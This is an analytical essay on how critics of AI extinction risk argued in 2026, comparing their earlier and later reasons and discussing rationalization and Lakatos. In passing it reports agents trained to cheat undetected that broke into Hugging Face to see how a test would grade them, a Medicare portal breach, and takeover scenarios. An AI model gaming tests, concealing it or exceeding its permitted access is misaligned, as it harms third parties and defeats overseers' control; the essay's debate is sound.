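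Mounk introduced Kaplan as someone who has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. Yet Kaplan compares extinction by AI to an alien landing, which nobody can rule out and nobody plans for, and calls it a "made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films. He counts biological warfare and possibly nuclear war as real existential risks. He thinks AI is powerful, so his skepticism depends on the premise that it is a tool with no aims of its own, and he objects to any language that suggests otherwise.

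Kaplan's account of the summer's events does little to support his confidence. A computer worm is also one program copied many times, and that does not make the networks it attacks any safer. If a leading company turned off the controls on a very capable system and then misjudged what the system could reach, that is evidence that control can fail, which is one of the steps a catastrophe requires. Biological warfare is also one of the main ways people might use AI to cause an existential catastrophe, so his two lists overlap. Mounk added that models train on the science fiction Kaplan complains about and might imitate its plots.

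Zack Korman made a similar argument in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), after an OpenAI agent breached a portal of the US health program Medicare. He argues that the real danger is mundane and that AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse.

Cal Newport (2026), a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about what they break along the way. He compares OpenAI's test to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects similar incidents in the near future, with "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

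Newport's argument still relies on a premise about AI capabilities. He writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will design better versions of themselves as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. An idea's age is not evidence against it, and he would have had better evidence in the case studies where agents did all the engineering for a research paper but showed poor judgment. His claim about larger models also has the same weakness as Marcus's in 2022, since companies now do much more than make models larger.

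His recommendation is close to that of the people he criticizes, and someone who fears extinction could support it as it stands. He wants outside intervention at OpenAI and Anthropic, which he thinks are too committed to superintelligence to reform themselves. He says this need not stall AI in general, because systems that play games, predict protein shapes or drive cars have little to do with language models.

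### Capabilities without consciousness

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal also see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they don't find this reassuring. They argue that governments, criminals and others can use powerful software to terrible effect whether or not it is autonomous or self-aware. They say they have no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse, and they approach AI the same way.

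Their explanation of the Hugging Face attack is more specific than Kaplan's. Training rewarded agents that cheated without being noticed, which reinforced both the cheating and the concealment. OpenAI then gave such agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards off. On this account, better security would have stopped the attack without removing these tendencies, so agents trained the same way should try similar things wherever they find another security gap.

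The two writers call the idea of misalignment incoherent. They say researchers apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores an instruction not to hack a website. In their view, the idea also assumes that humans share a single will, although armies are building autonomous weapons whose purpose is to kill. They are right that people use the term loosely, but loss of control requires only that a system act against its operators' intentions, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company.

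Skeptics point out that every high-profile incident involved models in training or testing, and none involved a commercial product with reasonable safeguards. They compare this to test flights, in which engineers push prototypes to extremes to find out how they fail. The comparison is imperfect because the summer's failures extended beyond the companies' own property.

They mainly propose to stop using extinction as the standard. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are not enough warheads, although hundreds of millions or billions of people might die. The same study found extinction plausible if AI secretly manufactured very potent greenhouse gases. The two writers find it strange to imagine an AI that can secretly take over factories to heat the planet but can't make more warheads.

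This is a good argument against judging every danger by whether it would kill everyone. It doesn't support putting present harms first, because a nuclear war that AI helps to start is not a present harm either. Preventing such a war would also require much of the same work on security and control as preventing extinction. By Ord's definition, a war that left survivors could still be existential if civilization never recovered.

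### Marcus on the timing

In early 2026, a few months before the incidents, Marcus published *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, which accused "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to destroy humanity, of bringing about what they feared. He argued that by announcing that language models would soon change the world, they had given the AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival. He also made the distraction argument, writing that "unrealistic melodrama" drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography. Yet Marcus had signed the pause letter himself, and he ended the piece by saying that even 10 or 20 years is not much time to make AI safe.

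He included a long passage from the summer of 2025 arguing that forecasts of general AI within two or three years didn't "pass the sniff test". He wrote that language models hallucinated, planned badly, and could not reliably tell the time, count letters or follow the rules of chess. He could hardly find a field in which they truly acted without human intervention, and he saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists except in menial work. His claim about autonomy looks much weaker after hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that nobody had asked for, and his claim about scientists looks weaker after the year's results in mathematics. Neither development disproves what he wrote about hallucination.

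After Coxon resigned, Marcus disagreed with him about the timing and thought he was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon. But in a passage that Talking Points Memo, an American political site, quotes in full, Marcus called Coxon's post "disconcerting (and plausible)" as a first-hand view of "dangerous thought processes" in two leading laboratories. Marcus found Coxon's description of the companies plausible but still did not accept his forecast. He now treated a warning about extinction as useful testimony, although a few months earlier he had blamed such warnings for much of the trouble.

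The writer at Talking Points Memo, who largely agrees with Marcus, also objects to numerical estimates of extinction risk, much as Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2024. He writes that people inside the companies announce their personal odds of extinction with no framework for estimating them and little knowledge of the fields in which the disaster would supposedly happen. He would rather think about an AI system that takes over the Pacific Northwest's electricity grid and locks everyone out. He calls extinction an unhelpful way to approach the subject "even if it is a very real risk", which is odd, since a very real risk of extinction would normally be a reason to think about it.

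### Whether the warnings serve the industry

Bender has held this view of such warnings since at least 2023, when she wrote on the social network Mastodon that "AI doomerism" is also hype. According to The Nation, she argued that software able to take over the world must sound amazing to a customer. In 2026 the science writer Philip Ball developed the argument in Prospect. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of stories about artificial beings, from *Frankenstein* to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *RUR*, in which manufactured workers wipe out humanity. He writes that the proper reply to the warnings concerns "the framing" and has nothing to do with probabilities.

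Ball quotes Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Bender argues that journalists believe people from the industry, whether they promise paradise or predict doom, and either ignore critics or pigeonhole them as skeptics. Ball also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would overlook who really holds power. Ball himself takes seriously risks such as stolen intellectual property, lost jobs, energy use and the power of an industry that seems to care less and less about democracy. He also mentions bioweapons, though he thinks AI's help with them might be hard to put into practice.

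Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, advised readers of the news site Zeteo to treat the industry's warnings with caution and compared Coxon's scenario to the plot of a science fiction film.

As in 2023, better models can't refute this argument, but it is about why people believe in the danger, not how large the danger is. Ball recounts that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that an estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", and that the interviewer could only gasp. That shows weak interviewing, but Hinton no longer works for Google, so he is a poor example of an industry promoting itself.

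The sharpest reply to critics who called the warnings marketing came from their own political side, when a columnist in the left-wing magazine The Nation asked how an employee who attacks his company as he leaves can be doing its marketing. Outside investigators exposed many of the break-ins, which companies are unlikely to have arranged as advertising. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

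The Pew figures are weaker evidence than the columnist suggests. Newport, who calls executives' dark warnings "doom trolling", thinks they are aimed at investors, and investors may like a frightening product that the public dislikes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The columnist concedes that years of these warnings did not stop investment, but sees no clear sign that they attracted it.

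The columnist argues that criminals could direct a similar swarm of agents at government websites or the controls of water treatment plants, and that this is reason enough to regulate aggressively, even for readers who do not fully accept the argument that AI could cause extinction. On this view, progressive critics can keep all their complaints about the companies and still fear the systems those companies have built.

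Gebru did not seem persuaded. When someone on X asked her to debunk a widely praised account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she had not spent decades on research to discuss "the Cookie Monster not being real". The Nation describes the account as overly anthropomorphized, so she may have been rejecting its description of the agents and not the break-in itself. Still, her argument was much the same as in March 2023, when she and her co-authors called digital minds "imagined", even though by September 2026 there was an actual attack to discuss.

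In November Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, announced that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, wrote in response, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. She added that there was no risk of superintelligence. Her warning about technofascists is stronger without that claim, because more capable systems would give authoritarian owners more power. Senator Bernie Sanders also fears the power of technology billionaires, and he wants Congress to ban developing superintelligence.

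### Pinker's letters to Alexander

Pinker admitted error more explicitly than anyone else who still dismisses the risk of extinction. On 20 September, Scott Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called formal debates with an audience vote a spectator sport that rewards one-liners, and thought bets should be about predictions people can check. He stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips, but insisted he was attacking an idea and not Alexander.

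Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item based on The Decoder's report of the letter. In 2022 the risks he took seriously were mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deceptive systems. Now they are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He thinks apocalyptic scenarios do nothing to reduce these risks, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

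Two older arguments still support his conclusion. One is that intelligence is not, in his words, "a quantity of power" that anyone can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. The other is that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate. In 2022 he mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a repost of the 2022 exchange on a forum for AI safety researchers, objected that Pinker did not seem to know about instrumental convergence. This is the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even without a lust for power, because both help it reach the goal. The Hugging Face attack is a modest illustration, since OpenAI's agents broke into the site to find out how a test would grade them. Pinker can answer that good engineering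 would block such shortcuts. That is a reasonable hope, but the disagreement is then about whether companies will do the engineering rather than about machines' motives.

Alexander soon replied with an open letter of his own. He objected that Pinker had doubted at each stage since 2019 that models would get much better, and quoted Pinker's 2023 remark about the newest system at the time, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander thinks the default assumption should be that each generation will be better than the last. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but knows of no good argument that it will do so just before machines reach human ability.

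He also returned to the AI Futures Project's comparison of intelligence with size, and cited a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that machines can never be larger than people. The joke counters the claim that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless, but it is weaker against Pinker's other point, that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment.

Pinker (2026) answered on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opened with the darker ending of *AI 2027*. In it, a superintelligent system cures most diseases and ends poverty, then in mid-2030 releases a dozen engineered pathogens in major cities, and drones kill the survivors. Pinker set this beside Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three, and remarked that they made extinction more likely than Marco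 Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He also noted that 2027, which *AI 2027* had given as the most likely year, was about six weeks away.

The passage he quotes puts the killing in 2030, so reaching 2027 would not refute it. Any detailed story about the future is also very unlikely to come true in its details, whereas Alexander's estimate covers every way AI might kill everyone. Pinker made a deeper objection in March 2023, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He objected that people who worry about AI begin with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. Each added assumption lowers the probability, but Carlsmith's chain of six premises still came to about 5%, which is far too high to ignore.

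Four days after his second letter, Pinker made his case again on Michael Shermer's podcast. Shermer (2026) introduced the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, by asking where the "precise-sounding estimates" of extinction come from.

### Watters's question

On the day Pinker's second letter appeared, Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, gave a talk for a series at California State University. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) compared two statements by Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2024 they had defined AI snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", and in 2025 they placed AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. She asked what had changed.

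She suggests that this may have been because people had got used to the deception, not because AI had begun to work as advertised. She rejects the doomers, who in her opinion exaggerate what AI can do and forget that societies can respond. She also rejects "normal", because the word suggests that technology always moves in one inevitable direction, called progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued in *Forces of Production* that engineers present themselves as neutral while serving the owners and agencies that employ them. She says that the doomers' account and the "normal" one both imply that people have no choice.

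The book Watters quotes partly answers her question. Its definition covers only some AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that most people can't yet tell the kinds that work from the kinds that don't. Their September essay adds to the answer, although it explains changes since 2025, not since the book came out. Watters's position doesn't depend on the answer, because she thinks AI is a major social problem whether or not it works.

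The table compares the arguments of critics from the earlier debates with what the same people argued in 2026.

| Critic | Earlier premise | Premise in 2026 | Earlier conclusion | Conclusion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Probabilities of extinction are too unreliable for policy (July 2024); AI spreads slowly and people can control it (April 2025) | Control is possible but needs urgent investment, and companies neglected it | Discrimination, inequality and surveillance matter far more than catastrophe | Preventing loss-of-control incidents is urgent, with cyberattacks the pressing danger; rogue agents are not catastrophic in themselves |
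| Marcus | Language models only match patterns (2020–2022); general AI within three years is not credible (summer 2025) | Extinction is not close, but the thinking inside the laboratories is dangerous | Unreliable AI could contribute to a catastrophe, so prepare (March 2023) | Prepare, and stop overselling how near general AI is |
| Pinker | General intelligence is a meaningless idea and larger models will keep blundering (2022); the case for doom piles up dubious assumptions (March 2023) | Models are more capable than he expected, but intelligence is not one quantity and brings no wish to dominate | No existential threat; unemployment, unfair sorting and deception matter | Most extinction scenarios are preposterous; bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents matter |
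| Bender | Models trained on form do not understand (2020–2021); talk of doom is hype (2023) | News coverage favors insiders' claims over other expertise, while companies gain power | Extinction talk distracts from present harms (2023) | Unchanged |
| Gebru | Digital minds are "imagined" (March 2023) | The danger is no more worth debating than the Cookie Monster | Present harms first | Unchanged |

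## Did the conclusion stay fixed while the reasons changed?

In 2026 Pinker gave up a forecast but kept most of the conclusion it had supported. Some observers think AI skeptics do this habitually. They say skeptics decided years ago that extinction by AI deserved little attention, and find another reason whenever a new model undermines one. Changing reasons can have innocent explanations, though it looks bad, and people who fear AI have done it too.

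### The charge

The journalist Jesse Singal made this charge against Bender and Hanna in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, writing that they were letting their "moral outrage about AI color their assessment of its utility". The occasion was Bender's suggestion that the writer Robert Wright ask a librarian, rather than a chatbot, for a first idea of why Rome fell. Singal thought this was silly, but he described librarians' work so flippantly that he later apologized to them, and he admitted making the same mistake he saw in Bender and Hanna. His complaint is about how useful AI is, not about extinction.

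Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, sorts dismissive press coverage into three "graduated forms": claims that AI is incompetent, that it is only a stochastic parrot, and that its economic impact is overstated. Similar reasons dominated in turn between 2021 and 2026. But Mounk found all three in the press at the same time, and he did not claim that any writer had moved from one to the next.

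*The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares left-wing writing on AI to conservative writing on climate change 20 years ago, which claimed that warming wasn't happening or, if it was, didn't matter. The essay also objects that Bender's central claim holds "in principle", so no improvement in the models could change it. This second criticism is nearly the opposite of the first, because it accuses her of keeping her reason as well as her conclusion.

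Ngo (2019), who was himself worried about AI, made the most exact version of this charge against his own field. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, he wrote that when a field's conclusions stay the same but its reasons change, this is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", meaning reasoning steered by what people want to believe. The same charge against critics of existential AI risk is that they ranked it below present harms first because models didn't understand, then because they didn't reason, and then because they would spread slowly. If the ranking never moved, it can't have depended on those reasons.

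Either side can easily question the other's motives, but describing an opponent's feelings can't settle the dispute. The writer Freddie deBoer thinks the enthusiasts have lost their standards. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he complains that Alexander, usually a rigorous writer, drops even minimal standards of evidence when he predicts that AI will make the whole field of medicine obsolete.

### Four explanations and the evidence that separates them

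Reasons can change under a fixed conclusion in at least four ways, and each should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What earlier writing should show | What should happen when a reason fails |
|---|---|---|
| People found reasons after the fact to protect the conclusion | The new reason is missing until the old one gets into trouble | Confidence stays where it was |
| People held several independent reasons all along | Both reasons appear while the old one still looks good | Confidence drops somewhat |
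| Different people became prominent | Each person gives much the same reason throughout | Newspapers quote somebody else |
| The conclusion itself changed | Old and new rankings differ | The person asks for different laws, money or research |

Philosophers call finding reasons after the fact "rationalization." Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2017), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, say it occurs when a factor with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favor a conclusion and then biases the person's search for justifications. Moral outrage would be such a factor, because whether a company underpaid its data workers is no evidence about whether its product works. But an outraged critic who weighs the evidence fairly isn't rationalizing, because the definition also requires a biased search.

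Expertise doesn't seem to help much. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) describe experiments in which Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people a series of moral dilemmas, then asked whether they accepted certain moral principles. The order and wording of the dilemmas swayed the philosophers' judgments as much as anyone else's. The philosophers were also at least as likely as the others to endorse a principle that made the manipulated judgment look reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that the process is largely unconscious, so introspection won't necessarily reveal it.

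A critic's sincere denial is therefore weak evidence, and so is an opponent's sincere suspicion. Dated writing is better, and the most useful kind is an "even if" sentence, in which someone who still believes the first reason says the conclusion would hold without it. DeBoer's reply to Singal contains one. He argues that language models can't stop hallucinating, then adds that even if the largest claims about AI's theoretical abilities are right, minor implementation problems have often wrecked forecasts about new technology. He held the capability premise and the diffusion premise at once, though both were familiar by 2026.

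*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning speakers give for their opinions on AI risk, records several arguments against extinction risk. Some speakers say that progress is narrow, some that developers will add controls step by step, and some that physical and infrastructural limits rule out a fast takeover. All of these arguments assume that decisive capability won't arrive suddenly, so a sudden jump would weaken them together.

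### What people wrote before the models improved

Pinker's case is the best documented. His *Enlightenment Now*, published in February 2018, a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, argues that being smart is different from wanting something, and that intelligence isn't a boundless power to solve any problem. He still relies on both arguments, so he did not invent them when GPT-4 answered the questions that GPT-3 had failed.

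Pinker did add forecasts about the models, and those went badly. In 2023, by Alexander's account, he pointed out that the systems of the day couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander is an opponent who chose which quotations to use, but the forecasts are on record. Pinker has since changed his list of serious dangers, which now includes bioterrorism and cyberattacks, yet in 2026 he dismissed most extinction scenarios about as firmly as he had in 2022. The timing of his arguments is consistent with his having independent reasons, but his steady confidence after the failed forecasts looks more like protecting a conclusion.

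LeCun's record is similar. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct that would make it want to dominate anyone. Carlsmith cited that article and a 2018 piece by Pinker in his report on power-seeking AI. LeCun's later remark that language models are a dead end is a separate argument.

Bender published her doubts about whether language models understand language before her best-known work on harms. The octopus paper, a dispute about research methods, appeared in 2020, and the Stochastic Parrots paper followed in 2021. This is only weak evidence against Singal's account that outrage shaped the technical judgment, because Bender had already written about bias in language data in 2018, and people may not publish their views in the order they formed them.

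Bender (2026) answers the general accusation in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, saying that she and Hanna wrote their book to reject a framing that AI's promoters share with people who fear it, and to redirect attention to the harms. Their concerns are the political economy of the industry and laws on data and labor. The Irish Times column had called such concerns "pre-existing anxieties", though also "fully justified". If the critics held independent reasons all along, their concerns should be pre-existing.

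But part of her answer makes the charge harder to dispel. Mollick had asked critics to try the hardest tests of what AI can do instead of walking away early. Bender declined because she doesn't think it is her job to help companies test or promote their products. That is a fair reason not to work for free, but it also removes one way she might learn that the models can do more than she thought, while she continues to dismiss warnings that depend on what they can do. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to a panel that Senator Sanders had held on AI's existential threat. The episode's description refers to his "descent into doomerism".

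Narayanan and Kapoor's record is mixed. Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, they responded to the pause letter with a post, using its title to criticize the letter for focusing on "sci-fi" dangers and ignoring the real risks. They published their argument about unreliable probabilities in July 2024 and the one about diffusion in April 2025. The ranking was therefore in print before the best reasons for it, which fits the charge. But most people also form a view first and then spend years finding out whether they can defend it.

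Two other facts count in their favor. In a 2019 talk on how to recognize AI snake oil, Narayanan said that face recognition and speech-to-text software had made genuine, rapid progress, and reserved his criticism for programs that claim to predict social outcomes such as crime. This partly answers Watters, who asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal", because Narayanan had never held that AI in general doesn't work. And in September 2026 the two called it urgent to prevent loss-of-control incidents, which their 2025 essay had not done. They would have had no need to say so if their only aim had been to protect the old ranking.

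The charge that critics kept their conclusion while changing their reasons doesn't fit Marcus. He has made roughly the same argument since 2020, that language models match patterns, and he never concluded that existential risk ranks below present harms. He signed the pause letter and has warned about catastrophe since 2023.

The three most common reasons also came largely from three different groups. Linguists and ethicists supplied the "parrot" argument, planning researchers and a team at Apple the doubts about reasoning, and two Princeton computer scientists the argument that AI is a normal technology. The Apple researchers drew no conclusion about extinction. Much of the apparent shift is therefore a change in whom journalists and their readers were quoting. Transformer's essay suggests one cause. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told its author that researchers who expect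 rapid progress have disproportionately moved to industry, partly because they need the computing power. People who listen mainly to academics therefore hear less from those researchers.

Studying "the skeptics" as a group also creates a selection problem. The group is defined by its conclusion, so anyone who changes their mind leaves it, as Hinton and Hofstadter did in 2023 when they dropped their old views and said why. The people who remain will look stubborn even if half of the original members updated exactly as they should have.

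The charge of keeping a conclusion while swapping the reasons may be fairest against commentators who took up each argument as it became fashionable, but nobody seems to have tracked them. A researcher could collect what several dozen columnists wrote about extinction in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and check who changed their reasons, who changed their conclusions, and who had said beforehand that their conclusion would hold even if their original reasons failed.

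### What it costs to keep the same probability

Some changes in reasons would be arithmetically suspicious whatever the motive. Suppose a skeptic in 2021 gives AI a 5% chance of becoming capable enough for a catastrophe within some period, and a 10% chance of causing one if it does:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

By 2026 the skeptic has watched the models improve and raises the first figure to 60%:

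0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%.

To stay at 0.5%, the skeptic has to lower the second figure to 0.005 ÷ 0.60, which is about 0.8%.

The second figure, the chance that capable AI causes a catastrophe, has fallen by a factor of twelve, from 10% to 0.83%. Improvement in the models doesn't justify that drop, so the skeptic needs separate evidence that capable systems are safer than they seemed. The drop takes the odds of catastrophe from 1:9 to 1:119. By Bayes' rule, the new evidence would have to be about 13 times as likely if capable AI will not cause a catastrophe as if it will.

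Evidence of that strength could exist. Years of tests in which controls held against very capable systems trying to get around them might come close. The incidents of 2026 don't come close, because they included a failure of control.

The skeptic has one legitimate way to lower the second figure quickly. The original 10% may have been an average over different ways that capable AI could arrive. Suppose the skeptic thought sudden and gradual arrival equally likely, with an 18% chance of catastrophe after a sudden arrival and 2% after a gradual one, which averages to 10%. If AI then clearly arrives gradually, the skeptic can drop to 2%. The total is now 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2%, more than double the original total even after the fivefold cut.

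None of this means that the ranking had to change. In the invented choice between reducing extinction risk and making hospital software safer, if the money removes only a millionth of the extinction risk, it saves 40 lives in expectation at a risk of 0.5% and 480 at 6%, compared with 1,000 for the hospital software. The hospital software still saves more lives at the higher risk, but its advantage falls from a factor of 25 to about two. A critic may be entirely reasonable to still rank present harms first, but probably not to be exactly as sure of it as in 2021.

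### What a second reason is worth

People who hold independent reasons often say that losing one of them makes no difference. It should make some. Suppose a critic has two reasons for the priority conclusion, each with an 80% chance of being sufficient by itself. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sufficient is

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96.

Then new models reduce the first reason's chance to 10%:

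1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.82.

The conclusion still has good support, but the chance that neither reason works has risen from 4% to 18%, so the conclusion no longer warrants the same certainty.

The drop is larger if the reasons share a premise. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control partly assumes that AI won't become much more capable than people who use AI, so evidence of unexpected ability weakens it too. If that evidence lowers confidence in the second reason from 80% to 40%, support for the conclusion falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 46%. Critics rarely check whether a single surprise could weaken several of their reasons at once.

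A critic can also win the confidence back. A third reason, independent of the others and also 80% likely to be sufficient, returns the support to about 96%. This is quite legitimate, and it is where the way people search for reasons starts to matter. Suppose that a bad argument has a one in ten chance of looking convincing to a person who would like it to be true. If that person goes through ten bad arguments, the chance that at least one convinces is

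1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

When someone is searching hard for a new reason to keep a conclusion, finding one is hardly evidence for it, since they would probably have found one even if the conclusion were wrong. An outsider who doesn't need the argument can weigh it without this problem, provided the argument is good.

### When a rescue is legitimate

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a theory from unfavorable evidence. As Godfrey-Smith (2020) explains in *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks*, Lakatos held that a research program has a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of other assumptions, and that scientists should change only the belt. But the changes should be progressive, meaning that they extend the program to new cases or make it more precise. If they only cover problems that have already come up, the program is degenerating and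 fills with ad hoc hedges.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later used the same method to explain Mercury's orbit and proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody could find. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Both attempts to save Newton's theory were worth making because astronomers could test them by looking for the planet.

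By this standard, critics may keep the conclusion that present harms come first as their hard core and change the reasons around it, as long as the new reasons make predictions that could prove wrong. The diffusion premise does fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor expected bottlenecks to persist as models improved, and the 2026 study of developers on GitHub then found such bottlenecks. Both also signed a list of forecasts with specific dates, and at least one of those forecasts already looks doubtful.

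The claim that models don't understand has changed too, but in the opposite direction. Bender now holds that even flawless performance would not show intelligence. In Lakatos's terms this change is degenerating, because it predicts nothing new. A philosopher of language could reply that the claim was always about what words mean and was never a research program.

Pinker's view that intelligence is not one quantity could prove either progressive or degenerating in Lakatos's sense. It implies that models will remain much worse at some tasks than others, however well they score in programming, and researchers can check that. The conclusion that present harms should rank above existential risk is harder to fit into Lakatos's scheme, because a ranking is partly a judgment about what matters. Observation cannot settle how to weigh a wrongful arrest today against a small chance of extinction.

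### Why a bad history does not refute a belief

Even if someone proved that a critic had picked the conclusion first and looked for reasons afterwards, the conclusion could still be true. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, notes that a person can be rationalizing however sound the justification is. A defense lawyer, for example, starts with the conclusion that the client is innocent and looks for arguments to support it. Some clients are innocent, and a jury that ignored the lawyer's evidence because the lawyer was paid would convict them.

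A jury should ignore the mere fact that a lawyer found something to say. Similarly, readers who can't judge the arguments about AI themselves and rely on someone's word have good reason to give that word less weight if the person's reasons keep changing while their confidence doesn't. That isn't a reason to give the opposite view more weight, since its defenders may have the same habits.

Philosophers disagree about how much harm rationalization does. The blog post *Rationalization* (2016) lists four costs that Schwitzgebel and Ellis had proposed, including overconfidence and the obstruction of peer criticism, and finds none of them particularly strong. In this debate, though, rationalization seems to obstruct criticism. If people's stated reasons are not the ones their belief rests on, refuting the stated reasons won't change the belief. Collecting GPT-3's answers to Marcus's questions in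 2022, for example, may have done little to change anyone's mind about extinction.

### The shift on the worried side

People who fear existential catastrophe have also changed their reasons, and they noticed the change earlier. Adamczewski wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and finds that Bostrom focuses on alignment, assumes that AI will probably become superintelligent in a sudden jump, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely.

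That argument depends heavily on the jump, which lets one system get far enough ahead of all others to take control and prevents people from solving alignment by trial and error. The jump also makes possible what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Without the jump, people would presumably catch weaker systems trying and failing to deceive them.

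By 2019 several prominent researchers had dropped the assumption. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that misaligned AI could gradually displace human values even if progress was smooth. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski thought that the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. He also found it unclear which arguments motivated people.

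The shift continued with *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any sudden advance or hostile machine. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. As AI replaces both, these systems need people less, and people become less able to influence them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes this account and Kasirzadeh's from the sudden takeovers in the older literature. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover as one challenge among many, including a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence and the risk of new weapons.

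A hostile reader could also accuse people worried about existential risk of changing their reasons while keeping their conclusion. On this reading, they first predicted that AI would seize the world overnight, then that it would do so slowly, and now that people will do it with AI's help, but their call for action never changes. Ngo suspected something similar when he wrote his warning. When a commenter who had been making other arguments since the early days pressed him, he offered three explanations: new people had joined and disagreed with the founders, some founders had changed their minds, or the founders had always held a wider set of views than readers noticed. He thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

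The dates also support this side, because Christiano, Grace and others had published gradual and misuse scenarios before GPT-3, so nobody invented them to explain away the smooth progress that followed. Carlsmith reports that for him the basic argument has stayed "pretty constant": advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reasons to disempower people. He doesn't regard a sudden takeoff as essential to it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* likewise describes the shift as lower confidence in a sudden jump, not a change in basic assumptions.

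One commenter on Ngo's post gave a reason why dropping the assumption might even strengthen the case. Successes in narrow tasks had made it more plausible that developers could build every component of a superintelligence directly, so there was less need to suppose that a weaker system would do most of the work by improving itself. An argument is stronger if it does not need the premise, so dropping it for this reason is progressive in Lakatos's sense.

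People worried about existential risk should also lower their estimate when one of their reasons weakens. Suppose someone in 2014 gives a 10% chance to catastrophe by sudden takeover and an independent 5% chance to catastrophe by gradual loss of influence, for a total of 14.5%. If years of steady progress reduce the first figure to 2%, the total should drop to 6.9%. It can rise again if capability arrives sooner than expected or new evidence supports the gradual route, but each of those claims needs an argument. Steady progress so far also doesn't rule out a later jump, for instance if AI companies automate their own research.

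At least one person publicly became slightly less confident that AI safety is important because the arguments for it had changed. This participant in the discussion under Ngo's post wrote that there had been more shifts than expected, and downgraded the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Hardly anyone on either side has written down a similar adjustment.

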